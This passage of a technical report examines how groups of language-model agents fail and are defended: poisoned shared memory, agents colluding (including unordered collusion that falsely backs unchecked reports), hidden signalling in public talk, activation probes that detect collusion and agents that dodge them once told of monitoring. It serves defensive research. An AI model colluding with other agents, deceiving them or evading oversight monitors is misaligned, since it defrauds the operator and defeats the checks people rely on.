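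*Addressing the state-layer gap in autonomous actor architectures*, a post by a developer using the name Character_Bison5968, proposes a shared store built on this idea. Copies of the store merge their data under rules that lead all honest members to the same result, and any member can permanently expel an agent caught signing two versions of the same record. The post gives no test results. Permanent expulsion could be too harsh, because an honest agent restored from an old backup might reuse a record number by accident.

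The log also cannot expose an agent that tells everyone the same lie. If two honest agents record different account numbers for a supplier, merging their copies of the log keeps both numbers but does not show which account to pay.

### Removing an entry and everything derived from it

Now suppose the false account number gets into trusted memory because an employee confirms it by calling the phone number printed in the same forged document. Over the next month, the agents write several entries that depend on that account number. The table shows what the company should do when the real supplier complains.

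| Entry | Based on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier has a new account | The forged document and the phone call | Withdraw it and restore the old account |
| 2. Two suppliers changed accounts this week | Entry 1 and one genuine change | Rewrite it without entry 1 |
| 3. The account on the invoice matches our records | Entry 1 | Withdraw it |
| 4. This supplier's invoices need no further phone calls | Entry 3 | Withdraw it and check every payment made under it |
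| 5. This supplier delivers on Tuesdays | Delivery notes, though the agent had also read entry 1 | Check it and probably keep it |

Deleting only entry 1 would leave the agents with a record that the account had been checked and a procedure for skipping the check. Yang and colleagues found that such derived entries are common. When their improved attacks resurfaced in a later task, the agent had retrieved at least one derived entry in 37% to 63% of cases, depending on the memory system. In up to 18%, it had retrieved only derived entries.

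The company could instead restore the whole notebook to its state before the first false entry. This is simpler but discards a month of correct notes. Castro and Liskov's method of restoring machines one at a time would not help, because every correctly working copy would hold the same false number.

To remove only the affected entries, the software needs a record of which entries each agent read before writing a new one. Following these links from entry 1 finds every entry that might depend on it, including the harmless note about Tuesdays. If the software follows only the sources that agents cited, it may miss an entry that the false number influenced without being cited. A sensible approach would be to set aside every entry that might depend on entry 1, then restore the ones that an employee or a reliable document can confirm.

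A withdrawal also has to reach every copy of the notebook. *Always-On Agents* warns that shared memory has the problems of replicated data, such as agents reading outdated versions when several write at once. A consensus protocol can ensure that all honest copies apply the withdrawal and other changes in the same order.

How well such recovery works in practice is still unclear. The tests of MemClaw cover one necessary step, following chains of derived entries. Yang and colleagues leave a systematic test of defences to future work. Rollback also repairs only the notebook. If the agents have already paid the €40,000, the company has to recover the money through its bank.

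### What strict control costs

Zha and Wang accept that their trusted store is less flexible than free-form notes. An agent might learn that one supplier's invoices often omit a delivery number and that a particular colleague can usually find it. That useful knowledge doesn't fit a field for accounts, prices or dates. The company could keep such notes in the candidate store for people to consult, but the agents wouldn't benefit from them.

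Filters that judge content can also reject useful notes. In tests by Torres and colleagues, AM-Sentry reduced answer quality only slightly with most models. But the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, blocked many legitimate entries, so companies that use small models to save money may lose the most from such a filter.

Checking entries one at a time can also miss records that become harmful only in combination with others or after a later trigger. Yang and colleagues cite MemPoison, a benchmark in which filters admitted such records. One note might state that a supplier is moving banks, and another that invoices with updated details need no phone call. Each could be true of some supplier, but together they would let the forged invoice through.

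Rules about sources also cannot detect an authorised writer who is wrong. The employee who called the number on the forged document had permission to approve the change, and the log would accurately record that approval. The company could require a second employee to confirm each new account using contact details it held before the change. That would be excessive for a note about delivery days, but two phone calls are worth making to protect a €40,000 payment.

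## The case for monitoring and isolating colluding agents

Signed messages and a guarded notebook would not have stopped the orders agent and the deliveries agent from colluding in the first invoice example. Both were genuine members of the group, neither wrote anything false in the notebook, and their unchecked reports looked like those of agents that had done their work.

A classical agreement protocol might outvote such a pair, but it leaves both agents free to try again with the next invoice. Researchers who prioritise monitoring want to find the pair and isolate it. This is hard because the agents are supposed to coordinate, so a monitor has to distinguish collusion from ordinary teamwork.

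### Instructions, incentives and parallel behaviour

Collusion is easiest to study when researchers tell agents to collude. In most experiments, they give some agents a hidden goal to work towards together, much as an attacker might after hijacking two members of a group.

Nobody gave the invoice pair such an order. They were told to keep the queue short, and backing up each other's unchecked reports was an easy way to do it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, reproduced an experiment of this kind, in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A software fault limited the length of their messages, so neither could send enough for the other to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded anyway. A language model that read the agents' explanations found reasoning about collusion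 in only two of the 229. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the rest were deliberate or just poor judgement.

Agents can also end up acting against other people's interests without exchanging messages. Suppose two sellers each pay €10 for an item and let software agents set their prices. Both earn more at €15 than if they undercut each other down to €11. Each agent sees the other's past prices and may learn that its rival soon matches any cut, so both stay at €15. Rose and colleagues cite two market experiments in which prices settled above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues (2020) used agents that learn by trial and error, and Fish and colleagues (2024) used language-model agents with no instruction to collude. A monitor would have to study the prices in such a market, because there are no messages to read. Forbidding collusion may not be enough either. Rose and colleagues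 also cite Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that prohibitions alone did not prevent collusion among agents under pressure to optimise.

Whether the pricing agents count as colluding depends on the definition. Rose and colleagues define a group as colluding if its members have communicated and all of them then take an action that the operator considers harmful. Communication can be indirect, such as observing one another's past actions, so pricing agents that watch each other could count. Two invoice agents that separately misread the same forged document would not count, because they did not communicate. Rose and colleagues would ideally also require that the communication caused the harmful actions, but they drop this condition because testing it would mean rerunning the conversation without the messages, which is not always possible.

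### Measuring how a coalition gains

The Δ measure from *Colosseum* compares the group's result with what it achieves in normal operation. Nakamura and colleagues also calculate a regret for each agent, which is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice:

δᵢ = max rᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x), with the maximum taken over agent i's possible choices xᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the reward credited to agent i, x is what all the agents did, and x₋ᵢ is what every agent except i did. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. It is positive when the members came closer, on average, to their own best outcomes than the other agents did.

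Suppose four agents each choose one of five jobs. The orders agent and the deliveries agent falsely tell the other two that the fifth job is taken, so no agent chooses it.

| Agent | Reward earned | Best reward available to it | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders (coalition) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Deliveries (coalition) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Budget | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Fraud checks | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The coalition's average regret is 0.5 and the others' is 5, so the coalition advantage is 4.5. The group earned 24 in total. If the best division of the jobs would have earned 30 and the worst possible result is 10, the group's overall regret is 6 out of 20, or 0.3.

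Luck or skill could also produce a positive advantage, so the figure means little without a comparison. Nakamura and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a private channel between two agents. The tasks were dividing software tickets, arranging meetings, and scheduling patients and moving supplies between hospitals. A language model also read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

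### Private talk and actual conduct

In the main experiment, the two agents with the private channel received the same instructions as the other agents. Across 19 models, the channel raised the collusion score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the agents may have gained nothing. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise their joint reward, it increased in 15.

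Even the change in conversation is modest evidence of collusion. In Nakamura and colleagues' example message, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests avoiding duplicates. On one of their scales, a score of 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point may partly reflect ordinary planning that moved to the private channel. The researchers also could not separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain in conduct over 50 paired runs, but they had picked it for the longer test because its effect already looked large.

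Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". It is more worrying for an operator when agents do collude but the group's results look normal, because a monitor that watches only those results would miss it. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the shared supplies. Coalitions that included it could follow an instruction to benefit themselves while the hospital's overall regret stayed at its normal 0.04 to 0.09. When told to do damage instead, these coalitions raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. The invoice company should therefore probably watch the orchestrator and the bank-details agent more closely than the agent that checks deliveries.

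Regret is better suited to audits than to live alarms. It requires a score for every possible outcome, and the company can't score a payment correctly until it knows that the invoice is forged. Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition.

### Testing for an unknown coalition

If a company runs seven agents and doesn't know which are colluding, it has 2⁷ − 7 − 1 = 120 possible coalitions of two or more to consider. Checking the agents one at a time may not be enough. Makins and colleagues (2026) found that attacks distributed across several agents can get past such checks.

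Rose and colleagues look for coalitions in the models' activations, the internal numbers that CP-WBFT's hidden-state probe also reads. Their probe learns the direction in which colluders' activations differ from honest agents' and scores each agent by how far its activations lie in that direction.

The next step is to combine the scores into one test for the whole group. A standard method asks, for each possible coalition G, how likely the scores would be if G were colluding, compared with how likely they would be if nobody were. It then keeps the largest ratio:

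Λ = max p_G(s) / p₀(s), taken over all possible coalitions G.

The monitor raises an alarm if Λ exceeds a threshold. Rose and colleagues show that two simple rules follow from this method if the scores are independent and normally distributed. Peak Suspicion uses the highest score in the group. Deception Split, which assumes two colluders among four agents, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

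If four agents score 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1, Peak Suspicion gives 2.0 and Deception Split gives 1.9. If the scores are 2.0, 0, 0 and 0, Peak Suspicion still gives 2.0, but Deception Split falls to 1.0. No known rule is best in every case. Peak Suspicion suits collusion that shows strongly in one agent, while Deception Split suits collusion that shows in both colluders.

Rose and colleagues tested three more rules:

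- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the average, the spread and similar features of the scores to a second classifier.
- Sorted Concatenation gives a classifier the full activations of all the agents, ordered from most to least suspicious.
- Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

NARCBench, the benchmark for these rules, has 50 training scenarios in which four agents vote as a committee and two of them may have orders to collude. Rose and colleagues applied the trained detectors unchanged to two unfamiliar settings. One contained six kinds of work, including code review, stock trading and news writing. The other was a blackjack game in which two players hid signals in ordinary table talk.

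The reported measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the training scenarios, every model reached 1.00 with at least one rule. The table shows the worst and best of the five rules in the unfamiliar settings.

| Model | Six kinds of work | Hidden signals |
|---|---|---|
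| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The results for hidden signals are impressive because reading the conversation was a poor way to detect them. Claude Sonnet, a language model, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games, even though it had seen examples from the training scenarios. Some agents can evidently coordinate through public messages that a text monitor fails to flag.

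The results for the other tasks are less reassuring. A defender would have to choose a rule in advance, and Activation Alignment was the best rule for GPT-OSS but the worst for the other three models. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the best rule for Llama caught 38% of the colluding groups. That threshold is approximate, because this part of the benchmark has at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of at least 2.8%.

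Performance also fell in larger groups. With eight agents running on Qwen3, the best rule reached only 0.64 to 0.74 on the six kinds of work, depending on how many agents colluded. In rounds where two agents approved each other's work without being ordered to collude, three of the five rules did no better than chance and the best reached 0.73. All these methods need access to the models' activations, so a company renting a closed model can't use them unless the provider runs the monitor.

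### Receiving an instruction and acting on it

In NARCBench, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. They generated 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews.

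A probe trained by the NARCBench method did not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained a stronger probe whose negative examples included refusers and honest coordinators. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and rescored the same public messages. Removing the text gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the fall. In repeat tests on code review and two other models, the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80, so the probe seems to detect something besides the instruction.

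To look for the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices can't rely on the instruction, because joiners and refusers both received it. The probe still scored 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers with the instruction removed.

The table shows how many attempts each monitor caught in the committee discussions before anyone had voted, with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate.

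| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 6% |
| Classifier that tracks which option each agent supports in public | 5% |
| Better of two language models reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices, plus honest examples | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers and honest coordinators | 86% |

Scoring before the vote matters because detection afterwards may come too late to prevent harm. After the vote, a rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990. The monitors that read only the discussion also had little evidence to detect, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the hidden goal before the vote.

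This criticism of the earlier scores is convincing, but a probe that recognises a malicious instruction can still be useful, because the invoice company may not know that a document contained a hidden order to one of its agents. In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents, so that no prompt mentioned it. The stronger probe ranked those agents above honest ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995.

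However, an alarm from such a probe is weak grounds for expelling an agent. If a fraudster messages the budget agent asking for help to push the payment through, a detector like AcMAS would probably flag the agent even if it refuses. For the probe trained on agents' own choices, the worst false alarms came from agents that had privately agreed on something honest.

Detecting collusion that nobody ordered is harder. The stronger probe did no better than chance on published conversations from the original version of the experiment in which agents approve each other's work. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. In the version run by Rose and colleagues, the agents' explanations almost never mentioned it. A company would probably need to monitor text, activations and results together, and it could still miss some cases. Knowing about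 the monitor can also change how agents behave. When Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents that a probe was monitoring them, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%.

### How many alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but honest groups vastly outnumber colluding ones if collusion is rare. Let π be the share of groups that collude, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and a the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

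πr / (πr + (1 − π)a).

Suppose the company's agents make 10,000 decisions a year and collude in ten of them. The table uses the rates Mohsin and Rahman measured.

| Probe | False-alarm rate | Colluding groups caught | Honest groups flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with refusers | 1% | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
| Trained with refusers | 0.1% | 7.0 | 10 | 41% |
| Trained on choices | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
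| Trained on choices | 0.1% | 2.4 | 10 | 19% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the better probe flags about 109 groups, of which 100 are honest. The stricter 0.1% threshold helps a great deal, but the company would need thousands of honest examples to set it. Even the 3,894 that Mohsin and Rahman had would produce only about four false alarms at that rate.

The real false-positive rate may also be higher than planned. When researchers moved a probe between committee discussions and code review without resetting its threshold, the rate rose from the planned 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At 4%, the invoice company would flag about 400 honest groups a year. It can correct for this by resetting the threshold on its own honest traffic, which requires no examples of collusion.

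A monitor can also gather evidence over several decisions by the same agents. Suppose the scores from each discussion are three times as likely under collusion as under honest work. The monitor multiplies these ratios, giving 3, 9, 27, 81 and then 243, so an alarm set at 100 is raised after the fifth discussion. By then, the company might already have paid four forged invoices. Rose and colleagues set out the theorem that limits false alarms. For an honest group, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/a is at most a, however long the monitoring continues. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole period, instead of 1% per decision. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of honest scores, and Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method at scale.

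Whether it is acceptable for only 8% of alarms to be correct depends on how the company responds to them. If it only delays the payment and phones the supplier, 109 calls a year are worth making to stop eight or nine payments of €40,000. Expelling two agents after every alarm, however, would disrupt 100 honest groups a year.

### Isolating a suspected pair

Suppose an alarm goes off before the payment leaves and identifies the orders agent and the deliveries agent. Alarms this early seem possible, since in tests by Mohsin and Rahman a live version of the stronger probe caught 93% of collusion attempts during the discussion, with false alarms in 0.8% of honest groups. One of their methods also identified the exact set of colluders without needing their number as an input, although on this benchmark this mostly meant identifying the agents that had received the instruction to collude.

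The company should first hold the payment and look for the source of the false claims. It can draw the discussion as a graph, with agents as points and messages as arrows. The detector *SentinelAgent* (He and colleagues, 2025) also represents agents' interactions as a graph. The company then follows the arrows back from the votes to pay. If the budget agent voted to pay because it had read that the goods had arrived, the arrow leads to the deliveries agent, which has no delivery note to support its report. The budget agent should stay in the group because it only repeated the false claim.

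This tracing works only if the log is complete. If the log omits the pair's side conversation, the two agents appear in the graph to have reported an order and a delivery independently. The company should therefore record every channel it provides, though agents may also find channels that nobody intended, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

Next, the company can cut links, starting with the private one. In a fully connected group of seven, cutting one link lowers the connectivity from six to five, which is still enough for classical agreement with two Byzantine agents. Removing both suspects leaves a group of five, which can tolerate only one Byzantine agent, so removing them on a false alarm would weaken the group.

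Closing a link doesn't prevent a suspect from voting or writing to the notebook, so the company should also suspend both agents' keys and any access tokens they hold or have passed on. Suspension is better than permanent revocation at this stage because most alarms are false. The company should also set aside the pair's recent notebook entries and anything derived from them.

Finally, the group has to decide again, because other agents may have believed the pair's reports, and deleting the pair's two votes would not correct for that. The company should start new copies of the remaining agents without the old conversation, give them the original documents, and have someone other than the suspects check the order and the delivery. With five agents and one tolerated fault, four matching votes would then be enough for a decision.

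Some evidence supports parts of this procedure. Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims to limit the spread of false information. Mohsin and Rahman tried a milder intervention than isolation. They erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the agents were writing, and the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. Neither they nor Rose and colleagues tested what happens when a group removes the agents flagged by a probe, so the harm from wrongly isolating an honest agent has not been measured.

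The company can also assess the suspects by rerunning the decision in a test environment, without making any payment. It could repeat the discussion several times with the private channel open and several times with it closed, since the same agents may vote differently on the same invoice. If the two agents report unchecked deliveries only when the channel is open, their private communication probably caused the false reports. If they do so either way, a more likely cause is a badly worded instruction to keep the queue short, and replacing the agents would not fix it.

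## Can language-model agents carry out an agreement protocol?

Once the company has isolated the suspected pair, the five remaining agents need four matching votes to decide on the invoice. The agents could exchange messages until they agree, or ordinary code could collect the votes, compare them and finalize the decision. The classical guarantees assume that honest members follow the protocol exactly, so this choice matters even without an attacker.

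### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz and colleagues asked the agents to reach agreement themselves in a seemingly easy game. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer any particular number. In every round, it sends the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. The agreed number is valid only if an honest agent started with it.

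Code could solve this in two rounds if every agent were honest. Each agent would announce its starting number, and all would then adopt the lowest. Agents starting with 12, 19, 30 and 44 would settle on 12. The agents in the experiment had no such rule and were instead prompted to look at what most agents were proposing and suggest a value that would help. An agent that averaged the numbers would propose 26, which would be invalid because no agent started with it.

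The agents ran on two versions of Qwen3, an open model. One version has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the other has 14 billion. The table shows how often the agents reached valid consensus in 600 games without any Byzantine agents.

| Games | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All 600 | 41.6% |
| Smaller model | 15.8% |
| Larger model | 67.4% |
| Larger model, prompt warns of possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
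| Larger model, prompt doesn't mention that possibility | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Most failures were timeouts. The warning about Byzantine agents also doubled the time the larger model needed to agree, although the game had none. A company that tells its invoice agents to distrust one another may therefore get fewer decisions, even when all of them are honest.

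### Adding one to four Byzantine agents

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents, instructed to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, to a group of eight honest agents running on the larger model. They report that a single Byzantine agent was enough to make the success rate collapse. The honest agents usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number, so the attack mainly harmed liveness.

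These adversaries were weak because they had to send the same message to everyone and could not pose as other agents or block messages. The groups with up to three Byzantine agents also satisfied the one-third bound, but the group with four did not, because tolerating four requires 13 agents and it had 12.

The game's rules and instructions may explain some of the timeouts. With three or four Byzantine agents refusing to stop, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round for the game to end. One line of the honest agents' instructions also required *all* agents to propose the same number, which a single Byzantine agent can always prevent, while other lines required only the honest agents to match. An honest agent that took the stricter line literally would have kept voting to continue.

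The validity condition was also stricter than any protocol could guarantee. If nine agents announce nine different numbers, nothing in the messages shows which number came from the Byzantine agent, so any rule for choosing a number might choose the Byzantine agent's. This probably made little difference, because few games ended with an invalid number.

### Trimming the numbers before the model sees them

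*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* describes a similar game with 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Some Byzantine agents pushed the numbers up and others pushed them down. The agents exchanged only numbers, without justifications, and played a fixed number of rounds. The game counted as a success if all honest agents agreed on a number, whichever number it was.

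According to the one-third bound, some algorithm can guarantee agreement among the 15 honest agents with up to seven Byzantine agents present, since 15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1. But the prompted agents' success rate fell steadily as Byzantine agents joined, and groups often failed with well under seven.

The researchers then applied a trimming filter in code, so each honest agent's model received only the remaining numbers. When f was set to the true number of Byzantine agents, the groups agreed in about 100% of the 30 trials at each setting.

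Smaller tests varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and set f too high. The table shows how many of the ten trials of each kind ended in agreement.

| Test | No Byzantine agents | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, temperature 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| No filter, temperature 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| No filter, temperature 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter with the correct f, all three temperatures | Not applicable | 100% | 90–100% |
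| No filter, comparison for the test below | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Filter with f fixed at 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is useful because a company rarely knows how many of its agents are bad. Setting f too high did no harm here, and it helped when every agent was honest. With 15 numbers and f = 6, the code discards 12 and leaves the three in the middle. All the agents then see nearly the same short list, so most of the agreement seems to come from the filter rather than from the agents.

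Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, by the paper's own method of calculating confidence intervals. But the difference between the filtered and unfiltered groups is too large and consistent to be chance. With six Byzantine agents and no filter, every trial failed, even when the agents had 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10.

The filter helped much less on a network with some links missing. The researchers checked every relevant way of dividing this network and confirmed that the classical method should work with up to four Byzantine agents. Within that limit, the agents often agreed even without the filter, so it added little. The researchers attribute this to the network being dense enough to be robust by itself. That explanation seems incomplete, since unfiltered agents did much worse on the fully connected network.

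On the fully connected network, the filter kept working beyond the one-third bound. As with CP-WBFT, this doesn't refute the bound, because the adversaries were weak. They pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes, and nobody had told them about the filter. The paper acknowledges that proposals within the honest agents' range could have evaded it. An insider that Ju and colleagues trained for a similar number game was a stronger adversary, reducing agreement among three honest agents from 46% to 14%.

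### Describing a rule and executing it

In both experiments, agents often failed to agree when the prompt explained the game and asked them to reach agreement. In the second, a few lines of code largely solved the problem. The experiments show that agents don't reliably work out how to agree on their own. Because neither prompt contained the steps of a classical protocol, they didn't test whether agents can follow one.

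A test with more capable models comes closer to that stronger claim. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, had five agents agree on a plan for a medical tracking app. Each agent described its preferred design with six numbers between 0 and 1, covering choices such as the type of database. When all the agents could communicate, the prompt gave each one a weight of 0.4 for its own numbers and 0.15 for those of each colleague. Applied exactly, the rule is

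new xᵢ = 0.4xᵢ + 0.15 × (sum of the other four) = 0.25xᵢ + 0.75x̄,

where xᵢ is agent i's number and x̄ is the group average. Each agent's distance from the average therefore shrinks to a quarter in every round. Code measured the disagreement and stopped the discussion once it fell to 0.05.

| Model | Disagreement at the start | Rounds needed if code applied the weights | Rounds the agents took |
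|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.80 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 2 | 9, ending just short at 0.055 |

The agents evidently didn't carry out the calculation, perhaps because the prompt also told them not to compromise their core values and presented the weights as a guideline. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas write that their mathematical guarantees hold for any model that blends proposals in the prescribed way. The guarantees therefore don't cover these models. When the researchers left out the instruction to compromise in every round, disagreement often grew.

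The trimming filter has a similar gap. The theorem behind it requires each honest agent to calculate its next number with a fixed formula, but in the Llama experiment the model chose the number. A model that received 20, 21 and 22 could answer 50, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the measured success rate of about 100%. For the guarantee to apply, code would also have to calculate the next number, which would leave the model with nothing to do in this game.

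In the invoice group, the model would still read the documents and answer "pay" or "hold". Code would sign the answer, send it, count the votes, apply the quorum and stop any agent from changing its vote after the count. This last step prevents the unstable majorities that *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* describes.

A model can also help write the protocol. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) first asked a general-purpose coding agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to improve an existing consensus protocol. The agent found only small gains in 20 attempts. Attempts 3 to 14 contained defects that could make the service unavailable even with a majority of machines working.

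The researchers then gave coding agents a library of known techniques, a modular code base and Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In about 24 hours, and at an estimated cost of $199, this system produced a new protocol. When half of the operations were writes, its average delay was 12% lower than the best existing alternative's. The proofs cover agreement but not liveness, and Burgelin and colleagues say human experts are still essential. The protocol also relies on simple majorities, so it would not suit a group with Byzantine members. Having a model write a protocol once, for people and a proof checker to examine, still seems much safer than having seven models improvise one for every invoice.

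### Whether stronger models agree more reliably

The models in the two number games had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models have. More capable models agree more often when no agent is trying to prevent agreement.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of 50 agents an arbitrary choice between two options. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and could change its own. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, a single curve described the probability that an agent chose the first option:

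P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. In that group, a model with β = 0 chooses at random, while one with β = 2 joins the majority 69% of the time.

The formula also helps explain why larger groups struggle to agree. Even when everyone agrees (m = 1), an agent with β = 2 still has a 1.8% chance of switching to the other option. If each agent has one turn, that produces about one dissenter in a group of 50 and nearly four in a group of 200. For most models, β also fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

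*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could communicate only with their neighbours in networks of 4 to 16 agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always agreed on either 0 or 1, while Llama 4 Scout did so 67% of the time. On a harder task, in which agents had to divide into groups so that no two neighbours were in the same one, the best model succeeded in only 62% of cases.

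A newer test gave the agents conflicting interests. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents choose between red and blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if everyone agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone agreed on the other, and nothing otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol agents agreed in 129 of 180 games. Agents running six open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games in the same settings.

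Model size alone doesn't explain the gap. When agents could send messages to the whole network, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 agreed in all 30 games and the 72-billion-parameter version in none. The larger model tended to stick to its preferred colour unless almost all its neighbours had chosen the other.

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached agreement still depended on how the network was arranged. In one arrangement, the agents formed nine tight clusters of four, with a few links between clusters. They agreed in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange messages, but never without messages. Jones and colleagues explain that agents that follow the majority can get stuck, because each sees its own colour all around it while another cluster has settled on the other colour. A program with access to all 36 votes would not have this problem.

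None of these tests with stronger models included Byzantine agents, and no published study seems to have repeated either number game with Byzantine members on a current frontier model. The small models' low success rates therefore may not apply to newer ones, but good results among cooperative agents don't show that newer models would withstand sabotage.

### From numbers to plans and judgements

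A trimming filter cannot sort written plans. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas therefore converted each plan into six numbers, but two plans with the same six numbers may differ in ways that matter. SAC, the method from Lee and colleagues, instead trims written answers by score, so its reliability depends on how well the model scores them.

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) studied judgements that depend on information from several agents. In one task, four agents each had a private fact about the coming week and estimated how many workers to schedule in each of three roles. In a harder task, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. After ten rounds, the group's decision was the median estimate for each role.

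Gao tested three GPT-5.6 models and three Claude 5.5 models. The decision counted as accurate if it was within one worker of the correct number for every role, and the agents counted as agreeing if their estimates for each role differed by at most one worker. Each row of the table covers 240 runs.

| Task and what the agents shared | Decision accurate | Agents agreed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts, estimates with explanations | 92% | 93% | 92% |
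| Combining facts, estimates only | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Reconciling facts, estimates with explanations | 68% | 42% | 38% |
| Reconciling facts, estimates only | 1% | 16% | under 1% |

On the harder task with explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 achieved both accuracy and agreement in all 40 runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 5 of 40. The agents knew that the decision would be a median, and nobody asked them to agree, so the disagreement doesn't mean that they tried to agree and failed. In 30% of the runs on this task, the median was accurate even though the agents still disagreed. A fixed rule such as the median can therefore produce a usable decision without consensus among the models.

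But a fixed rule cannot replace the explanations. When the agents sent only numbers, they almost never combined their facts correctly. The invoice agents would have the same difficulty if one knew the bank account had changed, another knew nobody had phoned the supplier, and both could send only "pay" or "hold".

Explanations also give a Byzantine agent a way to persuade the others. The trials of the trimming filter avoided this danger by allowing only numbers. The company could let its agents exchange facts in a fixed format and then have code collect a single final vote from each. This would prevent an endless discussion, but a false fact could still change several votes before they were collected, and the code would not detect the problem. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a valid leader that proposes deleting the only usable backup. A classical protocol would make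 every machine carry out the deletion correctly.

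## Do the voting agents fail independently?

Three of the seven agents can be wrong at once, even if code counts their votes correctly. A protocol designed for f = 2 withstands any two bad agents, even if they collude, but guarantees nothing if three are bad. The company therefore needs some reason to believe that no more than two agents will fail on the same invoice. The usual reason is that the agents fail independently, meaning that an error by one doesn't make an error by another more likely.

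### Seven voters, each wrong one time in five

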